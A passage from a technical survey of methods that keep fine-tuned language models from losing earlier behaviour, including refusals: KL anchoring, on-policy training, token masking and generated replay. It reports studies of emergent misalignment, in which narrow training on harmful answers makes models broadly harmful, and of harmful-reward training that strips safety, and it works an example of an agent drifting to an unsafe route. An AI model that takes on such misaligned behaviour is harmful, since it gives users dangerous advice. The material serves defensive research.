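Some harmless training prompts trigger refusals in the original model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 100 Alpaca examples and rewrote each instruction in four versions that Llama 3.1 8B was increasingly likely to refuse, while leaving the harmless answer unchanged. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. Training damaged safety more on the sets that the original model refused more often. Training on the same answers with their original instructions barely changed the model's safety score, from 1.01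 to 1.00. A KL penalty on the rewritten prompts would detect the loss of refusals immediately, but the ordinary prompts would produce few refusals to measure.

A developer can also compute the penalty on publicly available harmful requests or on generated text. Neither needs reference answers, because the original model supplies the probabilities that the fine-tuned model should match.

### The precursor in image recognition

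The idea of matching the original model's outputs on new data comes from Learning without Forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem developed for image classifiers and published in full in 2017. Suppose a network can recognise 100 kinds of object and its developer wants to add 20 kinds of bird. The method first runs the bird photographs through the original network and records its probabilities for the 100 old classes. The photographs may contain none of those objects, but the probabilities still show how the network responds to the images.

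The developer then adds new outputs for the birds and trains the network to predict the bird labels with the new outputs while still reproducing the recorded probabilities with the old ones. Matching the recorded probabilities is a form of distillation, with the original network as the teacher. Li and Hoiem also flatten both the recorded and the current probabilities, so that the small ones count for more.

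The distillation loss is closely related to the KL penalty. Before any flattening, the cross-entropy between the recorded probabilities p₀ and the new ones p is

$$-\sum_k p_0(k)\ln p(k)=\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)+\text{constant}$$

where the constant does not depend on the new weights. Minimising one therefore minimises the other.

A language model uses the same outputs for its old and new tasks, so when the training data and the original model differ on the next token, the task loss and the KL penalty push the same probabilities in opposite directions. In the image classifier, the bird labels and the recorded probabilities apply to different outputs and conflict only through the shared layers. KL anchoring should therefore hinder new learning more in a language model, especially when the new task contradicts the old one.

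### A direct comparison of five defences

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) tested whether KL anchoring prevents the loss of existing behaviour and whether it blocks new learning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question.

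The experiments used low-rank adapters on Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, trained for one pass over 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers to innocent questions. Four separate datasets covered code, law, medicine and security. The test for general misalignment used 24 open-ended prompts unrelated to the training data, made from eight questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

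They also counted misaligned answers to held-out questions from the training domain. They treated a high count as good because it meant that the model had learned its narrow task. No developer should want a model to give bad medical advice, so the count is best read as a measure of how much each defence interferes with learning.

The defences work as follows:

- **KL anchoring** uses the training examples themselves for the penalty, with λ = 0.1.
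- **Feature-distance regularisation** penalises the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, measured at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vectors** are directions in the activations. The researchers subtract the average activations for answers written under a helpful system prompt from those for answers written under an "evil" one. They add the result to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. The training data then has less reason to move the weights towards that persona.
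- **Inoculation prompting** gives the model a system prompt during training that tells it to be evil and malicious. The developer drops the prompt afterwards.
- **Interleaving** mixes in examples from a public instruction dataset, here equal to 5% of the training data. The table shows both a random sample and a selected one.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | Legal data: general misalignment | Legal data: in-domain misalignment | Medical data: general misalignment | Medical data: in-domain misalignment |
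|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| None | 25.29% | 22.73% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL anchoring | 2.21% | 8.73% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| Feature distance | 26.75% | 22.03% | 20.21% | 51.27% |
| Persona vector | 1.00% | 3.93% | 0.17% | 29.67% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.46% | 18.07% | 9.75% | 52.47% |
| Random safety data | 2.33% | 21.20% | 4.42% | 52.00% |
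| Selected safety data | 0.79% | 21.73% | 1.48% | 52.35% |

KL anchoring removed more than 90% of the general misalignment on all four datasets, but the model also learned much less of the narrow task. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The paper also reports two different figures for KL anchoring on the legal data at the same λ, 2.21% in one table and 2.96% in another.

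The selected safety data did best overall. To choose it, Kaczér and colleagues compared an aligned model with models that they had deliberately misaligned on other domains. They scored each candidate example by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\epsilon}$$

where L is the loss on the example's answer. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the aligned model but not to a misaligned one. Many top-scoring examples were refusals, and these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out by keyword. The method relies on outside data and on several extra models, so it is well short of data-free.

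KL anchoring was clearly better at keeping the model coherent. After training on the legal data, 2.3% of the model's general answers were incoherent with KL anchoring, compared with 15.0% with selected safety data and 22.7% with no defence. The original model's rate was 1.1%. This is a strong reason to choose KL anchoring for a developer who wants the model to behave as it did before.

The ranking also changed with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, general misalignment on the medical data was 7.89% with 5% selected safety data, 2.50% with KL anchoring and 0.38% with the persona vector. Raising the share of selected data to 20% reduced misalignment to 1.17%. Inoculation prompting, which had been weak in the smaller model, cut misalignment on the legal data from 40.83% to 4.50%.

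Feature-distance regularisation had almost no effect on either general misalignment or learning at any of the five strengths tried. All five may have been too weak, so a stronger penalty could still work. Alternatively, the penalty may protect too many features at once. *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves only the activations that govern refusals, and reports attack success rates close to the original model's with competitive performance on the new task.

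### Why the right strength is hard to choose

The best λ differed sharply between datasets in the 7-billion-parameter model.

| λ | Code data: general misalignment | Code data: in-domain misalignment | Legal data: general misalignment | Legal data: in-domain misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01% | 51.60% | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 23.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 18.38% | 19.57% |
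| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 2.96% | 9.20% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.04% | 0.63% |

Setting λ = 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment with the code data while barely impairing learning, but it left most of the misalignment in place with the legal data. A developer who doesn't know what might go wrong has no obvious way to choose λ.

KL anchoring can badly obstruct a new task, as Kaczér and colleagues found in a test with harmless data. They trained the model to simplify arithmetic expressions, first with the usual symbols and then in three versions that changed the symbols' meanings, for instance by swapping plus and times.

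| Training | Usual symbols | Plus and times swapped | Second altered version | Third altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| With KL anchoring | 48.2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

KL anchoring gave the best score with the usual symbols, but the model learned nothing under it when the symbols were altered. With altered symbols, every other defence let the model learn about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did.

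This failure is more extreme than the formula predicts. Suppose the original model gives the new correct token a probability near zero. If the task loss and KL(original‖new) are averages over the same tokens, the combined loss is lowest when that token's probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For λ = 0.1, this is 91%. With KL(new‖original), it would still be about 69% for a token that the original model gave a one-in-a-million chance. A penalty this mild should not keep the score at zero. The penalty may have been much stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests, for example if the software summed it over tokens but averaged the task loss. It is therefore not safe to compare λ values from different papers or copy them.

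KL anchoring did not impair learning when the model was trained to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6% and KL anchoring reached 44.6%. That small advantage comes from one run, and Kaczér and colleagues left out KL anchoring when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The answers are in the passages the model is given, so the original model may already have assigned the right words a reasonable probability. In the altered arithmetic task, it would have assigned the right answers a low probability.

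They also tested the defences in reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with no defence and to 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a penalty of 1.0. Adding the persona vector, a defence that did well in supervised training, cut accuracy to 38% at full strength.

These experiments show that KL anchoring can stop narrow training from having broad effects, but the conditions favoured it. The training data paired harmless questions with bad answers. The original model would have answered those questions well, so the penalty acted directly on the change from good answers to bad ones. When the training data is entirely harmless, the behaviour at risk is the refusal of requests that don't appear in the data. Kaczér and colleagues did not measure refusals. They also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026),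 who found that broad misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

### Staying close without a penalty

Training on a model's own answers can keep its outputs close to the original's without any KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and measured how far its scores fell on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, although its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

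Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, which means the model trains on answers it has just written. Suppose a model gives two correct solutions to a problem probabilities of 9% and 1%, and the other 90% goes to wrong answers. Rewarding any correct answer shifts the two solutions towards 90% and 10%, which keeps their ratio the same and gives a KL(new‖original) of 2.3 nats. Supervised training on a textbook solution that the model would have written once in 10,000 attempts pulls it towards a distribution with a KL of 9.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the correct policy closest to the original, though neural networks don't meet the proof's conditions exactly.

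They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(original‖new) measured on the new task's prompts, which requires no old data. They found this in a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further only to label digits as odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each quantity accounted for.

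| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by old-task Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Total weight change | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance, essentially the quantity that EWC penalises, did much worse, even though the researchers computed it with the old task's data. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

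Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether closeness to the original model, rather than reinforcement learning itself, prevents forgetting. In the digit task, any even digit is an acceptable label for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels are fully correct. They calculated the correct set closest to the original network's predictions. For example, if the network gave an image of an even digit a probability of 0.4 for "4", 0.2 for "2" and 0.4 for the odd digits combined, the label would be "4" two-thirds of the time and "2" one-third. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Labelling every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1" is equally correct, but training on those labels caused much more forgetting.

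This is strong evidence about the cause, but only in the small network. Nobody can calculate the ideal dataset for a language model in the same way, because there are too many possible correct answers.

Some movement is unavoidable. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits KL(original‖new) into the cost of changing the success rate and the cost of rearranging probabilities within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. If a model's success rate rises from z to α, the first cost is

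$$z\ln\frac{z}{\alpha}+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha}$$

Raising the share of correct answers from 60% to 90% moves the model's outputs at least 0.31 nats (KL divergence) from the original's, however the developer trains the model. Any divergence beyond that is avoidable. According to the same paper, a model trained on its own answers can still diverge more than necessary if a teacher that scores each token gives higher scores to correct answers other than those the original model tends to produce.

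### How fresh the model's own answers must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in larger models. The researchers trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) and measured the average drop on other tasks. A negative drop is an improvement, and all figures are percentage points.

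| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
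| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Their reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, which could have explained the result. When they removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

They attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence, measured here against the ideal policy for the new task instead of the original model. Supervised training minimises KL(ideal‖model), which penalises a model for missing anything the ideal policy does. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖ideal), which penalises it for doing things the ideal policy would not. On the usual view, a model should forget less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning, because supervised training spreads probability widely and so keeps some on old behaviour.

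In a simulation where a single bell curve stood for the whole model, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than supervised training. The result reversed with two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve into place and left the old one nearly intact, while supervised training took probability away from the old one. When the new task was further from the old knowledge, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this with a proof that, under reinforcement learning, the pull on the old curve is limited by how much the two curves overlap. A new task such as arithmetic may overlap very little with refusals, but one full of borderline medical or security questions could overlap with them a lot.

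In supervised training, it matters how often the developer generates new answers. Chen and colleagues found that training on correct answers sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting. Sampling again from the current model at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting.

Their results also weaken the claim that KL predicts forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU, training on its own initial answers moved it less than training on another model's answers (a KL of 39 against 48), but it forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). KL separated reinforcement learning from supervised training well, but it did poorly at predicting which of two supervised datasets would cause more forgetting.

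### Leaving out the surprising tokens

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to keep the existing answers but leave tokens to which the original model assigns low probability out of the loss. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) run the training answers through the original model once and calculate each token's perplexity, which is one divided by its probability. They then exclude every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 40%. This removes roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and requires no old data.

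They trained adapters on MBPP, a set of Python problems, and tested the models on mathematics, science and database queries. The table gives relative changes from the original Llama 3 8B.

| Training answers | Change on other tasks | Change on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Human-written, rephrased by the model | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| The model's own correct answers | +3.1% | +1.6% |
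| Human-written, surprising tokens left out | −0.2% | +3.2% |

Masking the tokens took under five minutes of computing, while generating and filtering the model's own answers took almost 17 hours. In this study, training on answers sampled once from the original model was enough to prevent forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found that it was not. The use of adapters and the difference in tasks may explain the conflict.

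Gentler training again explains part of the benefit. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁷, ordinary fine-tuning on the human-written answers reduced performance on other tasks by only 1.6% and raised it on MBPP by 1.3%.

Wu and colleagues also compared masking with a KL penalty and report that masking did better, with a gain of 3.1% on MBPP against 2.2%. That is a difference of two problems on a test of 378. The KL-trained model's weights also showed no change at the reported precision, so its apparent gain of five problems may be mostly noise. This is too little evidence to rank the two methods.

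Masking should have the same weakness on altered arithmetic as KL anchoring. If plus means times, the correct answers are tokens to which the original model assigns low probability, so masking would remove them from training.

### Does the pattern hold for safety?

Most of this evidence concerns capabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their other tasks but reported only averages, which could hide a large change in refusals. Wu and colleagues did check refusals after training on Python, but ordinary fine-tuning caused no loss to prevent, since Gemma 2 2B refused 98.5% of harmful requests before it and 98.8% after. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced that model's performance on other tasks by only 1.7%, compared with 38.2% in their main experiment.

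*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more direct support. It trained models of several sizes for safety with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the per-token KL divergence from the earlier model grew. Because both scores fell, the models may have deteriorated generally, and the result doesn't show that KL divergence would detect a loss confined to refusals.

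Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as correct mathematics answers or working code, maintained or improved safety on five benchmarks. Some of their comparisons are between publicly released models that differ in training data as well as method, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They also offer a theoretical explanation. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy reweights each possible route r to an answer by its success rate g:

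$$p^{*}(r)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

If success and safety are statistically independent, this reweighting leaves the average level of safety unchanged.

That assumption is reasonable for school mathematics but not for every task. Suppose an AI agent takes a safe route 90% of the time and an unsafe route 10% of the time, and the safe route succeeds in 50% of attempts and the unsafe route in 90%. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the unsafe route's share from 10% to 86%. Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on the loss of safety, but in this example the limit exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

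Their theorem also does not cover prompts outside the training data. It describes the best policy for each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on mathematics can change how it responds to a harmful request.

Deliberate attacks can remove a model's safety without reducing its capabilities, even when the model trains on its own answers. *Bait* (2026) reports that several studies have found that reinforcement learning with a harmful reward destroys safety more thoroughly than supervised training on harmful examples, while leaving the model's capabilities intact.

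On-policy training can help safety when the developer is training for safety. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had reasoning models write their own answers and learn from a frozen copy that had extra safety instructions. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on answers prepared in advance. The changes were concentrated near the early tokens where a model commits to complying or refusing. If refusals depend on so few tokens, the average KL over long mathematics answers could easily fail to show that the model has lost them.

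Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one aligned model on harmless tasks, varying the method, the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. For each resulting model, they would measure KL on the task's prompts, KL on a varied set of harmful requests, the attack success rate and over-refusal. If KL on the task's prompts predicted the attack success rate well, a strictly data-free penalty could be enough to protect refusals. If only KL on harmful requests predicted it well, the developer would need to find or generate such requests to use in the penalty.

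## Can the model generate a substitute for its missing training data?

A KL penalty needs text for comparing the new model with the original, and the original model can write that text. Generated replay mixes such text into fine-tuning in place of the missing data. In experiments, it has preserved general knowledge and skills well, sometimes better than real examples from the earlier training did. Its effect on refusals is much less certain, because a model that writes freely almost never produces a harmful request.

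### From a frozen copy to a mixed dataset

An early version of the idea, Deep Generative Replay (2017), needed a separate network to produce imitations of the old training examples. A language model is already a generator, so the procedure is simpler:

1. Before training, the developer saves a frozen copy of the original model.
2. The developer samples text from the copy, starting from a few examples, an empty prompt or the marker that opens a user's turn.
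3. A filter removes empty, repetitive or otherwise poor samples.
4. The developer mixes the remaining text with the new task's examples.
5. The model trains on both parts, with a weight λ on the generated part:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

The replay loss can be either a next-token loss or a KL loss. The next-token loss trains the model to predict the sampled tokens, as with any other training text. The KL loss applies KL anchoring to the generated text, with the copy's full probabilities as the target. The developer can delete the copy after step 2 if they use the next-token loss, but normally has to keep it running during training if they use the KL loss.

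### Same goal, different noise

On text sampled from the original model, the two losses have the same goal. Let p₀(x) and p_θ(x) be the probabilities that the original and new models give to a whole text x. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The second term is the ordinary next-token loss on generated text. Minimising it also minimises the KL divergence, because the first term does not depend on the new weights.

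Each training step is noisier with the next-token loss than with the KL loss. In the earlier example, the model refused a request with probability 0.95 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after. The gradient of the loss with respect to the refusal's logit is the current probability minus the target. With the KL loss, the target is 0.95, so the gradient is always 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35. With the next-token loss, the target is 1 if the sampled answer was a refusal and 0 if it was not, so the gradient is −0.40 in 95% of cases and +0.60 in the other 5%, which still averages −0.35.

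The next-token gradient stays noisy even after the model has fully recovered. Once the model's refusal probability is back at 0.95, the KL gradient is exactly zero, but the next-token gradient is still −0.05 or +0.95, depending on the sample. Large batches and low learning rates average out this noise, but with small batches the model keeps drifting.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that replacing the sampled token at each position with an exact average over the vocabulary leaves the expected estimate of the KL divergence unchanged and never increases its variance.

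*Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses on identical generated text. It used a 219-million-parameter diffusion model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. After the model had learned two tasks in turn, its average loss was 0.237 with full probabilities and 0.291 with sampled tokens. Its loss on the first task rose by 0.085 with sampled tokens and did not rise with full probabilities. The method keeps some of the old prompts, so it is not data-free. A lower loss didn't guarantee better answers. With this method, Qwen3 1.7B retained fewer correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, although it kept the right answer format.

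The two losses no longer train the model towards the same target once the text stops being a fair sample from the original model. If a filter removes refusals, for example, the next-token loss trains the model on a set in which borderline requests nearly always get an answer. With the KL loss, the filter changes only the text on which the developer compares the two models, and the penalty still pulls the model towards the original's probabilities, including its probability of refusing.

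### Starting from a few examples

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), Huang, Cui and colleagues gave an early demonstration with chat models. They showed a base model two examples of an old task at a time and had it write more. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers, because they were often poor. Finally, they grouped the results into 20 clusters and kept the examples nearest the centres.

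The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat after it learned five tasks in sequence, averaged over three task orders. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with reference answers.

| Replay data | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | −25.7 |
| 1% of the real old data | 50.2 | −3.3 |
| 10% of the real old data | 50.5 | −2.6 |
| Generated examples | 52.6 | −0.2 |
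| All tasks trained together | 52.8 | – |

Replaying generated examples worked better than replaying real ones, partly because the model had written the answers itself. Replaying real questions also worked better when Huang and colleagues replaced the real answers with the model's. This fits the evidence that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting.

In one task order with the base Llama 2 model, the final score was 52.6 with generated replay, 29.2 with an equal penalty on all weight changes, 15.9 with EWC and 17.7 without protection. EWC may have scored low because its penalty strength was poorly chosen.

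Another test more closely resembled preserving what a model learned from alignment data. It used Alpaca 7B, a Llama model trained on 52,000 instruction examples. Learning five new tasks cut the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 21.1% to 8.8% without replay, but only to 19.7% with generated replay. Replaying real Alpaca examples worked about as well, at 20.1%. Replay protected knowledge less well. The model's MMLU score fell from 41.0% to 37.1% with replay and to 34.1% without it.

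The generated examples in these experiments were based on real ones, about 1% of each old task's data and 0.1% of Alpaca's. A developer with none of the original data could write some examples by hand, since new examples of the same tasks worked almost as well. But the developer would need to know which behaviours to illustrate, and the model is unlikely to generate many examples of those the developer overlooks. Keeping the examples nearest the cluster centres also favours typical requests over unusual ones.

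### Starting from an empty prompt

In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) gave the model no examples, only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and let it continue. OLMo 1B, a base model, produced passages such as the start of an article about the coronavirus pandemic. Bansal and Sanghavi then fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics, using the next-token loss and several data mixtures.

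| Training data or method | Existing skills | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.50% | 1.59% |
| Mathematics only | 23.55% | 29.49% |
| With the original model's answers to the same problems | 25.05% | 19.71% |
| With real pre-training text | 24.73% | 15.09% |
| With text from an empty prompt | 28.24% | 29.34% |
| Mathematics only, with an equal penalty on weight changes | 27.28% | 28.43% |

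Text the model generated from an empty prompt preserved most of its existing skills and barely weakened the new one. The model's own answers to the mathematics problems were a poor choice because most were wrong, so the model learned both right and wrong answers to the same questions.

Surprisingly, generated text did better than the real pre-training text. For the table, Bansal and Sanghavi chose the amount of generated text that worked best, which was half the amount of mathematics data. With equal amounts of the two, the scores were 27.38% and 26.00%, still well ahead of real text. They suspect that the real text is too noisy. Another possible explanation is the choice of loss. No model reproduces its training corpus perfectly, so next-token training on real text pulls the model towards the corpus, while training on generated text pulls it towards its behaviour before fine-tuning.

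The "existing skills" average includes MMLU, on which the original OLMo scored 24%, about chance, so there was no skill to lose on that test. Most of the recovery came from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score fell from 25.6% to 11.5% without replay but only to 23.2% with it.

Replay also preserved a reasoning habit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to think through problems at length, often writes "Wait" before correcting itself. On medical questions, it did so 4.9 times per answer before fine-tuning on medical data, 2.4 times after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.2 times after fine-tuning with replay. Its average medical score was also higher with replay (52.5%) than without it (48.1%). The replay data, which the model generated from an empty prompt, often contained "Wait". Bansal and Sanghavi did not test refusals, which would be much rarer in such text.

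### Starting from the user's turn

Text generated from an empty prompt mostly resembles web pages, papers and code, but a chat model learns how to respond to users from conversations. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) therefore gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user request, which they then had it answer as usual. They collected 4 million such pairs. The technique works even on models whose developers excluded users' messages from the training loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models may have implicitly memorized the instructions.

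Barbero and colleagues measured how close such samples come to the real data, using OLMo 2, whose post-training data is public. The average similarity to the nearest real example was 0.892 when they started from the user's turn and 0.857 when they started from an empty prompt. Even with a million samples, the model reproduced some training examples much more closely than others, especially those that occurred in many versions or resembled pre-training text.

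Barbero and colleagues also retrained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples in place of the original ones. The new model did as well as the original on most tests and better on grade-school mathematics, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 66.2% to 50.3%. They suspect that too few of the generated examples exercised that skill. Replay is easier, since the model already has the skill and only has to keep it, but it may still fail to preserve behaviours that the samples underrepresent.

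In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) used reconstructed instructions for replay. They sampled 100,000 instructions from Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote three answers to every instruction. All three models then graded all nine answers, and the highest-graded answer went into the dataset. The final mixture was 83% reconstructed data and 17% medical questions.

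The original model averaged 39.00 on four general benchmarks, and the model fine-tuned with the reconstructed data averaged 39.21. Replacing the reconstructed data with each of eight public instruction datasets gave averages from 35.91 to 38.81. The simplest version of the method, which used one unfiltered answer from Llama itself, matched the best public dataset at 38.81. Selecting answers and adding other models raised the average to 39.21.

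That improvement makes the method less suitable for preserving behaviour. If GPT-4 writes the answer to a delicate medical request, the fine-tuned model learns GPT-4's way of handling it. Ding and Wang's main comparison also includes no medical scores and no run without replay. They trained for one pass at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, which is low enough that the model might have forgotten little even without replay.

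### From arithmetic to Verilog

*Forgetting in Language Models* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of when generated replay works. Its first experiment trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot each earlier task. When it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks, sampled from a frozen copy of itself before each new task, it forgot nothing.

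They then trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the mathematics but made it worse at predicting the web text. With a low-rank adapter, the model learned less and forgot more. The KL loss caused the least forgetting, and it worked as well with generated text as with the real web text. The next-token loss did only slightly worse.

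Each sample from these small models started with a label for the dataset it should imitate. According to the paper's appendix, a plain start token would not have indicated which dataset to imitate, so the model's measured loss would have risen even if it had forgotten nothing. An outsider working with a commercial chat model would not have such labels.

The most realistic experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's own training data is not public, so for replay they used either text that Llama generated from an empty prompt or text from OLMo 3's public pre-training data.

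The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting with both kinds of text. The next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning without replay. The researchers suggest that this loss forced the model to learn another unfamiliar distribution. The KL loss uses the public text only to compare the two models' predictions, so it doesn't matter that Llama would have written something different.

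Developers can therefore often skip the generation step and compute a KL penalty on public text. But the text Llama generated from an empty prompt looked like its pre-training data. The first three samples were the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code, none of which resembled a conversation. The three knowledge tests also did not measure whether the model still behaved like a chat assistant.

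Replay can sometimes help with the new task too. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing in generic pre-training data raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2% in models with 8 billion parameters. The experiments used real data, so it is unclear whether generated text has the same benefit.

### Full models and faster training

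Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no room for anything new. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. The researchers trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with one trained on 20 per parameter. They then trained both on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect their English.

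The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models did not reach the target level of Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same starting quality, larger ones forgot less, but adding replay made more difference than adding parameters.

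These findings matter for commercial models because companies often train small models on far more text than is efficient, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, to make them cheap to run. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would hold 2 to 4 gigabytes, far more than a few thousand customer-service examples take up. But only the unused part of that capacity matters, and the researchers inferred it from model size and training loss instead of measuring it directly.

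They also tested different learning rates on 6-million-parameter models, training each to the same level of Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and brought no further benefit. With replay, a model could train at a high rate, finish much sooner and still forget little.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. Repeated fine-tuning is much harder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, taught models 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, generating 300 replay texts before each new set. At the end, the models retained on average 1.2% of the answers with ordinary training, 8.1% with the best single method, and 34.9% with a combination of replay, penalties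 on changes in outputs and weights, and adapters merged into the model after each task.

Exact recall of thousands of arbitrary facts is a hard test, and 300 texts cannot cover them. The replay texts in each round also came from the latest model, which had already forgotten part of the earlier material. A developer who mainly wants to preserve the original model's behaviour can avoid this by keeping the original weights and sampling from them every time.

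### Replay in a full model release

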